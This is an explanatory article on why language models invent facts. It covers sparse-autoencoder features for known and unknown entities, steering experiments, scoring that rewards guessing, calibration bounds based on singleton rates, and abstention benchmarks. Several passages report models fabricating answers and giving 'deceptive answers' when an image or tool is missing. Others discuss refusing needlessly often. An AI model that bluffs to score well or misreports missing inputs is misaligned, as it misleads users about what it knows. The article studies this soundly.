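Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts listed there, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

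These labels are rough, as the paper acknowledges. A model might correctly guess a song's genre without having learned about the song, or have learned a lot about a film but not the particular facts in the database. The standard for "known" is also low. By a similar rule, a novel would count as known if the model could give its author and year of publication, even if it had learned nothing about the plot.

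At each of its layers, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite such a list as a sum of a few standard patterns:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here *x* is the model's list of numbers, each *d* is a fixed pattern, each *a* measures how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. Most of the *a* values are zero for any token. Researchers call the patterns features because many respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or tone.

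Ferrando and colleagues recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. They then gave each feature a score:

score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature active on 90 per cent of the unknown names and 5 per cent of the known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. For features that respond to known names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. To find a general signal, and not one limited to obscure songs, they compared features by their lowest score across the four types of name. They excluded any feature active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers of the model.

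The "known" feature the researchers found was active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tried 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. Features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and features for known names were active less often. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the rough labels.

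### Turning the features up

A feature could respond to unknown names without affecting what the model writes. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each type and changed its internal numbers while it processed them:

new *x* = *x* + *α* × *d*

where *d* is the feature's pattern and *α* sets how much of it to add. Without any change, the model declined some of the questions. With the "unknown" feature strengthened, it declined almost 100 per cent of them, for all four types of name. The same change made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

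Strengthening the "known" feature had a much smaller effect, reducing refusals only slightly overall. But it did lead the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The unmodified model declined to answer when asked about him.

The additions were large, about twice the overall size of the model's own numbers at that point. They show that the feature can cause refusals, but not how much it contributes to them in ordinary use. Another experiment is a better guide to that. The researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" pattern, and it then refused much less often. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were in the same direction but weaker.

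Adding more of the feature does not always make the model more honest. A Gemma chat model answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. With a small amount of the feature added, it answered only Germany, and with a larger amount it replied that it had no access to such information. With still more, it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, although the players in the study were basketball players. The largest amounts produced broken text.

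The features seem to act partly on recall. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and when Gemma answers a question about a player, some of them move facts from the player's name to the place where the answer begins. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that weight, even for a name the model knew, so it probably made the facts harder to retrieve as well as making a refusal more likely.

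Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on the base model, but the same features changed the behaviour of the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have used a signal that the base model already had. Google included examples that encourage refusals in the post-training data for Gemma 2, and the model may have learned from them to decline questions about unfamiliar names.

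The signal doesn't make a model good at answering questions about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Asking a chatbot "Do you know this novel?" may therefore be a poor way to find out whether it does, although Gemma 2 2B is a very small model from 2024.

Another feature, in an older Gemma chat model, responded to phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Its activity just before an answer helped to predict whether the answer would be wrong. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, this activity could be used to identify the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers excluded questions that the model declined, so the wrong answers were ones the model gave despite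 this signal.

### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name, and it apologised and declined to say. But when they gave it only the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a conversation format, it continued with "pickleball".

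The format of a user's question followed by an assistant's turn was enough to activate a group of features that promote refusal, so declining seems to be this model's default. A familiar name turns this default off. For Michael Jordan, features linked to known people and known answers suppressed the refusal features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

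The default can fail when Claude recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher. Some of the features for known names were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline there too.

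This supports their explanation that Karpathy's name switched off the refusal even though the model could not reliably name one of his papers. But these effects required large changes, and some changes did not work as expected. For example, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, although a similar change worked on a famous player in Gemma. The researchers also chose to present cases in which their method had revealed something, and they say the features they identified are only part of the mechanism.

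### A famous author's obscure book

Neither study included questions about novels, so applying their results to book reports is an inference. Suppose Birgit Lund were as famous as Agatha Christie, but *The Holm Ferry* were still her least-read book. Her name would probably activate the features for known people and weaken the default refusal, even if the weights held nothing about Karin or the ferry. The model would then write a report and probably fill it with events typical of Lund's better-known novels.

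The summer reading list would fit this explanation. Isabel Allende and Andy Weir are familiar names, and the chatbot credited them with books that don't exist, much as Claude credited Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. The summaries of *Carmilla* may also fit. A small model could easily recognise the title of a famous vampire story without having learned its plot, and so write about Countess Dolmancé instead of declining to summarise it. But nobody examined the features in either case.

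Some evidence also goes against the inference. "20 Angry Men" activated Gemma's "unknown" feature, even though it closely resembles a famous title. A request for a report on an obscure novel includes both author and title, so a familiar author might weaken the refusal while an unfamiliar title strengthened it. The question about Karpathy contained no unfamiliar title. An experiment could give models the same invented titles under the names of famous and unknown authors and count the refusals. If the inference is right, models should decline less often when the author is famous.

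A model also has more ways to begin a report than a one-word answer. It can open with true sentences about the author's life and usual subjects, and once it has begun confidently, it is likely to continue that way when it reaches the plot.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors survive post-training because of the tests that developers use to compare models. They also argue that base models will make some errors even if their training data are correct.

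Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Suppose a test asked for the heroines' names in 1,000 obscure novels, and the model's best guess for each, like Ingrid, had a 4 per cent chance of being right. Guessing every time would earn about 40 points and produce about 960 falsehoods, while answering "I don't know" every time would earn nothing.

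OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a real example. It compares two small models, both without web search, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column of the table shows what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On a leaderboard that counted only right answers, o4-mini would come out slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

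Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks widely used to compare models. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but its marking guide suggests that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders may sometimes accept a convincing bluff.

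The mathematics is sound, but it only describes the best strategy for a test. That strategy affects chatbots if developers choose their models and training methods partly by test scores, which they probably do, though this is hard for outsiders to measure. Kang and colleagues found some direct evidence that scoring matters. When they trained Llama 2 with a penalty for false claims, it wrote fewer of them.

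### Taking points off for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is

0.75 / (1 − 0.75) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points

(The September 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that doesn't follow from its formula.) The expected score of an answer is then

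*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

The expected score from answering is above zero only if *p* is above 75 per cent, so the model scores better on average by answering when its confidence is above 75 per cent and abstaining otherwise. A threshold of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of zero gives the usual scoring, with no penalty.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
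|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (the name Ingrid) | 0.04 | −0.92 | −2.84 |
| 60% (a vague theme) | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With a penalty of 3, a model should leave out even the vague statement that *The Holm Ferry* is about family, unless it has better evidence than the title and author.

School examinations have used similar penalties for wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT and the Indian entrance examinations for engineering and medicine. Researchers had also tried such penalties on language models before. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes. They want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, because otherwise a model that abstains often or one that guesses often could score best, depending on a penalty that neither was given. They also want developers to add the threshold to the benchmarks they already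 care about, since a separate test for hallucinations has little influence if all the others reward guessing.

Researchers could also test whether a model responds to a stated threshold by asking the same questions at 50, 75 and 90 per cent and checking whether it abstains more often and makes fewer mistakes as the threshold rises.

### The cost of declining too often

One drawback of a penalty is that a program could beat some models by answering every question with "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, that program would score 0 on SimpleQA, while the two small models would score −4 and −51 out of 100.

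In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. They point out that a model that never answered would have come fourth, so such a score can't measure usefulness on its own. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

Needless refusals lose correct information. If a calibrated model has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each of 100 questions, a confidence threshold of 75 per cent would make it decline them all, losing 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. Someone trying to remember which novel had a ferry in it might accept the 40 mistakes, but Steven Rosenbaum should not have, because he was putting quotations into print. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical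 because the harm differs between users and tasks. They would settle for a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as it is explicit.

Long answers cause another difficulty, because in the paper's basic framework one falsehood makes the whole response an error. If a book report had 40 sentences, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, it would be free of errors only about 67 per cent of the time. At a confidence threshold of 75 per cent, the model should then refuse to write the report, even though almost all of it would be correct. The paper suggests that it would be natural to consider how many errors a long answer contains. It also acknowledges that the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question.

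The proposal also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate enough to use. If a model gives the name Ingrid a probability of 90 per cent when that name is right only 4 per cent of the time, it will answer under any of these rules and lose points.

Scoring can't fully explain when models guess. Anthropic and Google had trained Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 to decline some questions while the usual benchmarks still gave no credit for declining. The incentives were also the same when Claude invented an answer about Karpathy and when it declined to give one about Batson. Scoring may affect how often a model declines overall, but name recognition better explains why it declines one question and answers the next.

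### A missing picture and a missing book

Declining should be easiest when the request shows that something is missing. OpenAI tested this by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.

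OpenAI trained GPT-5 for such situations by removing important content from some requests, disabling search tools in others, and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The system card reports the results of several tests on GPT-5 and o3, all with reasoning turned on.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers when the image is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers when the browsing tools don't work | 61% | 11% |
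| Deceptive answers in coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model declined | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was also large with the broken tools, which are relevant to books because an assistant may search for the text of a novel and find nothing. It was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are unanswerable or leave out necessary details. GPT-5 still failed to decline almost half of the questions that it should have declined.

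The company was testing its own product, and some of the tests closely resemble the model's training. The results show that training can make a model much more likely to say that material is missing, but they don't show that GPT-5 would decline to report on an obscure novel, because a request that names a book doesn't look incomplete. A model needs the chart to answer a question about a chart, but people often ask for the plot of *Hamlet* without attaching the play, and a model can answer from memory. With *The Holm Ferry*, the model has to detect that its own weights lack the information it needs.

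Jackson and colleagues asked models questions without giving them documents or search tools, and told them to answer only if they were confident. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the rest, when it could have declined to answer.

### How often models decline in 2026

The questions in that benchmark cover law, health, business, the humanities, science and software. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, has continued to test new models. Its net score gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and scales the result:

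net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong, without declining any, would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

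In November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8. At one point in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, according to Artificial Analysis, and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon still scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

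The next table shows how differently models can reach such scores. The published results include at least two figures for each model. The others follow from the definitions and may be a few points out. Because of rounding, the first three columns don't always add up to 100.

| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
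| GPT-5, original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5, original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5.5 got many more questions right than GPT-5, but it was no more likely to decline when it didn't have the right answer. Much of its improvement came from having more knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer roughly two-thirds of the time instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1 and declined far more often.

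Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, Fable leads by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 1, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. With a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a 75 per cent confidence threshold, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. However, the instructions did not ask for 75 per cent confidence, and both models might have declined more often if they had.

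A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model knows much. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. It probably declined to answer almost everything it didn't know, which would have been most of the test. In the October results, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, but its net score was not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

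The questions were deliberately difficult, so the models would probably make fewer mistakes on everyday requests. The models scored almost the same on the published and unpublished questions, so they probably did not do well just by memorising the published set. But the questions had short, definite answers. Jackson and colleagues also told the models that abstaining was better than being wrong, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for 800 words on *The Holm Ferry* seldom tells it that it may decline.

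## Why facts are invented even when the training data are correct

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of his doctoral dissertation.

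| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek | *Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning* | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama | *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games* | MIT | 2007 |
| The dissertation itself | *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

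Newer chatbots made the same kind of mistake in November 2025, when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked them what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026, the version of this work published in *Nature*).

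A false web page could explain one wrong birthday, but probably not three different ones from the same model. Kalai and Vempala had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a base model can be expected to make mistakes like these even if every sentence in its training data is true. The 2025 paper extended the analysis to questions and to the answer "I don't know".

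### Facts without a pattern

The proof concerns what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a particular restaurant, which nobody could work out from reading about thousands of other people's lunches. Birthdays are also arbitrary, since knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next one. Kalai and Vempala call facts that do follow a rule systematic. A model can learn that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without seeing that comparison, because one rule covers all such pairs.

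A model can therefore learn an arbitrary fact only from text that states it. Einstein's birthday is on a great many web pages. Another person's may appear only in an obituary, and many people's appear nowhere. If the training data answer a question exactly once, Kalai and colleagues call that question a singleton. The singleton rate is

*sr* = number of singletons / number of training examples

### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

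Singletons, the items that appear only once in a sample, can be used to estimate roughly how much the sample is missing. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a sample contains ten sentences about birthdays: four about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's and one each about three little-known people's. The last three are singletons, so the method estimates a 30 per cent chance that the next sentence will be about somebody not yet in the sample.

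To see why, we can remove one of the ten sentences at random and check whether the other nine mention the same person. There is a three in ten chance that they don't, because three of the ten sentences are singletons. In those cases, the removed sentence is about someone who doesn't appear in the other nine. Removing one sentence matters in a sample this small but not in a large one. With 100 million examples, the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use puts the estimate within about 0.06 percentage points of the true figure, with 99 per cent probability.

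A singleton rate of 20 per cent for birthdays therefore means that about a fifth of new sentences about birthdays would concern people missing from the corpus. A model with a perfect memory would get all the singletons right and fail only on the missing people. Real models probably do worse, because they often learn little from a single copy, as experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest.

### From writing statements to classifying them

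A gap in the corpus doesn't by itself produce a falsehood. To connect the two, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is true, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of its test statements come from the same source as the training data, which they assume has no errors. The other half are plausible false statements picked at random.

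Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |*E*| plausible false statements, the model "accepts" a statement when its probability is above 1/|*E*| and "rejects" it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

*err* ≥ 2 × *err*ᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here *err* is the probability that the model writes a false statement, *err*ᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test statements that it classifies wrongly, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

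The proof deals separately with the two ways of misclassifying a statement. One is to accept a false statement. Half of the test is spread evenly over |*E*| false statements, so each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The model accepts a statement only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|. It is therefore at least twice as likely to write a false statement that it accepts as the test is to contain that statement.

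Now suppose the true statements that the model rejects make up 20 per cent of real text. A calibrated model also puts about 20 per cent of its own probability on statements that it rejects. Very little of this can go to true statements, since there are at most |*V*| of them and each gets 1/|*E*| or less, so nearly all of it goes to false ones. True statements make up only half the test, so rejecting these causes errors on 10 per cent of it, and the model again generates false statements at about twice its error rate on the test.

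If a person is absent from the corpus, the model has no basis for telling their correct birthday from any other date. On average, it misclassifies half of the test statements about such people. Doubling that half gives one, so the model's rate of false statements is close to the entire share of text that concerns people absent from the corpus. The singleton rate estimates that share.

### The bound, worked through

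For arbitrary facts, the result is

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The symbols now apply to questions and answers:

- *err* is the probability that the base model answers wrongly, if questions come up as often as they do in the training text. "I don't know" doesn't count as an error.
- *sr* is the singleton rate.
- min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. For a birthday it is 364, ignoring 29 February. The 2 above it stands for the two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know".
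- *N* is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. This term allows for an unlucky sample.
- *δ* compares the model with real text. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|*E*|. Then *δ* is the difference between the total probability it gives them and the share of real text that they make up.

Suppose that 20 per cent of 100 million training examples about birthdays are singletons. Then 2/364 is about 0.0055 and the next term is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.0146, so

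*err* ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − *δ* ≈ 0.18 − *δ*

A base model with perfect calibration would give a wrong birthday at least 18 per cent of the time.

| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Lower limit on errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 − *δ* |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − *δ* |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 − *δ* |

The theorem gives a weaker lower bound on mistakes for a model trained on a million examples than for one trained on 100 million, because the allowance for chance is larger. Training on fewer examples wouldn't reduce the mistakes themselves.

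Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the limit. It memorises every answer in its training data and picks a date at random for everyone else. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most

0.20 − 0.20/365 + 13/10,000 ≈ 0.201

The lowest error rate that a calibrated model can reach is therefore somewhere between about 18 and 20 per cent.

For country capitals, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound is below zero and gives no reason to expect mistakes. Models do rarely get capitals wrong.

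### Why calibration forces the error

Text prediction on a phone shows how predicting text well can conflict with stating only what is true. After "had a tuna", good suggestions include "sandwich" and "salad", because those words often come next. But if the same software generated a whole sentence about who ate what, where and when, the sentence would almost certainly be false. To predict new text well, a model has to give some probability to statements that were not in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the many plausible false ones, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

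If questions about birthdays in the training text are nearly always followed by a date, a model that matches the text will also answer with a date. For a person missing from the training text, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Ordinary training pushes *δ* towards zero. Suppose a model gives too much total probability to its favoured answers, those above the threshold. Scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the average of −log *p*, which the first stage of training minimises. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small *δ*. This is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have a *δ* of zero but would be useless.

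A model that gives the birthdays it has memorised and answers "I don't know" about everyone else never makes a mistake. If the training text always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on answers that make up only 80 per cent of real text. Its *δ* is therefore 0.20, and the bound becomes 0.18 − 0.20, which is negative, so no errors need occur. But the model is a bad predictor because it gives zero probability to a fifth of the real answers, and the first stage of training would penalise it heavily for this.

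### What an assistant can do that a base model can't

An assistant can therefore still make few mistakes under this bound, as long as post-training moves it away from the probabilities of its corpus. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. In their plain-language companion to the paper, they likewise reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain.

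OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning is consistent with this. Kalai and Vempala think post-training traded calibration for fewer hallucinations, but the measurements show only the loss of calibration. They also come from a multiple-choice test, whereas the theorem concerns the probabilities of whole statements, a difference that Kalai and Vempala acknowledge.

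In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to make assistants abstain. They had four chatbots answer each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice, and each model then compared its own two answers. If the answers agreed, the system gave the first one. Otherwise it declined. This might work because a model that has to make up a date may well make up a different one next time, as the three birthdays suggest.

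| Model | One answer: right | One answer: wrong | After comparing two: right | After comparing two: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated by subtraction from the published scores. Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. All four models also lost some right answers, which would count against the method on tests that reward guessing. The method would also miss an invention that a model repeats every time, as it would "Ingrid" at a low temperature.

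### Names and plots in little-discussed novels

The heroine's name in *The Holm Ferry* is close to an arbitrary fact, because nobody could work out "Karin" from the title and the author. If only one review mentions her, her name is a singleton. The harbour master's name may not appear in any review. Many novels must be like this, so a base model is likely to invent names for their characters even if every review in its corpus is accurate.

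The theorem fits novels only loosely, because it assumes that all possible answers to a question are equally likely. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, describes a similar assumption in the original proof, that a model has no reliable signal for telling facts from falsehoods outside its corpus. If a novel is set on a Danish island, a model does have a weak signal. Ingrid is a better guess for a character's name than Elara, though still usually wrong.

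The bound also depends on the number of possible answers. A heroine could have any of hundreds of names, so 2/min|*E*| is small. But the question of whether Jens survives has only one wrong answer, so the term is 2 and the bound falls far below zero. The theorem is therefore more useful for names, dates and titles than for plot turns.

It is also unclear how to count singletons in a novel. The theorem treats each training example as one question with one answer, but a novel is one document that may contain the name "Karin" a thousand times. Kalai and colleagues don't estimate a singleton rate for details of novels, so nobody can use their formula to predict how many a model should get wrong.

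Users may ask about books other than the ones the web discusses most. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when questions don't match the training text. That seems right for questions about obscure novels, but someone who asks only about *Hamlet* should see fewer errors.

### Facts that the corpus repeats

Invented titles, such as those in the summer reading list, are harder to explain this way. Kalai and Vempala argue that authors and publishers want publicity, so even an article that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university's web page and in several indexes. Few titles, apart from very recent ones, should therefore appear only once in the training data. The theorem does not explain why a base model would invent references to books and articles, yet models have often done so.

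The reading list may be a partial exception, because it was supposed to contain new books. For older titles, Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model's weights may lack room for them because they have to store so much else. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a poor model, one that represents the facts badly even though the data contain them.

The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the sentence begins with "She" half the time and "He" the other half, the model gets at least half of the endings wrong, however many correct sentences it has trained on.

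Gemini's mistake about the depth of the blood in *Carmilla* is probably of this kind, since the correct figure very likely appeared more than once in the model's training data.

### Tests with film facts and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons (facts that appear only once in training) and false statements by controlling how often each fact appeared. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and consisted of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained very simple models on 10,000 of these facts and had each model generate another 10,000. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

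The result is in the direction the theory predicts. The error rate was only about half the singleton rate, but the bound permits this if calibration also got worse, which it did. However, Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check whether it held. Their models also generated each item from only the one before it, so they could easily attach one film's director to another film's year. Some of the false facts may therefore come from a poor model rather than missing data.

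They then trained four small, older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies that gave a person's birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. The singleton share ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and produced fewer false statements.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made calibration worse. They trained the smallest model normally for two-thirds of the training time, on data with a singleton share of about 28 per cent, then repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times. False statements fell by about 40 per cent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. This fits the theory, in which a larger *δ* allows a smaller error rate.

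The explanation Miao and Kearns suggest also implies a limit on how much the method can help with book reports. Repetition makes the model more likely to generate facts it has learned well, which helps when the model can choose whom to write about. But someone who asks for a report on *The Holm Ferry* has already chosen the subject, and repeating facts about other novels won't supply Karin's name.

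The 40 per cent also comes from a T5 model. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition late in training increased the number of false statements. Repetition at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues write that this work "largely corroborates" their result, but the two groups are not fully independent. The journal version of the experiments, published in February 2026, lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and Vempala. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also relies on Miao and Kearns for empirical support. A test by another group, with a larger model and ordinary text, would be more convincing.

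### What a corrected corpus would still lack

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, so correcting the corpus can't remove the limit. Kalai and colleagues conclude that removing errors and adding examples of "I don't know" would not get rid of most hallucinations. Adding such examples makes a base model abstain about as often as its corpus does, but doesn't teach it to abstain on exactly those questions whose answers are missing.

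Correcting the review of *The Holm Ferry* would help with the error about Jens's drowning but not with the invented letter. Adding several accurate articles about the novel to the training data could help more, because some of the missing facts would then appear repeatedly.

Fuller corpora have limits, however. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. Each new batch of reviews, for example, covers some novels that no earlier review discussed. Removing duplicates from training data can also leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

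## Two false terms that models repeated: "vegetative electron microscopy" and "bixonimania"

Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes that everything in the training data is true, so it can't explain why a model repeats somebody else's mistake. These errors are usually hard to trace because the same false statement may appear on many web pages. Two false terms are easier to trace because they are so strange that a model is unlikely to produce them by chance. "Vegetative electron microscopy" looks like the name of a laboratory technique but came from mistakes in scanning and translation. "Bixonimania" is an eye condition that a Swedish researcher made up to see whether chatbots would repeat it.

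### Two columns and one dot

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. A scanning electron microscope makes an image of a sample's surface by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. In bacteriology, a vegetative cell is one that is growing and dividing rather than dormant as a spore. The word appears in this sense in two papers that *Bacteriological Reviews* published in the 1950s. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) explain in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* that digitising these papers joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

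Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reproduces part of a page from 1959. A line in the left column is about the vegetative cell wall, and the line directly opposite it in the right column mentions electron microscopy. A reader would connect the two only by reading across the columns instead of down them.

In 2017 and 2019, the same term appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When the publisher MDPI later corrected another paper containing the term, it changed the wording to "scanning electron microscopy", which supports their explanation. The digitization error and the translation error seem to be unrelated.

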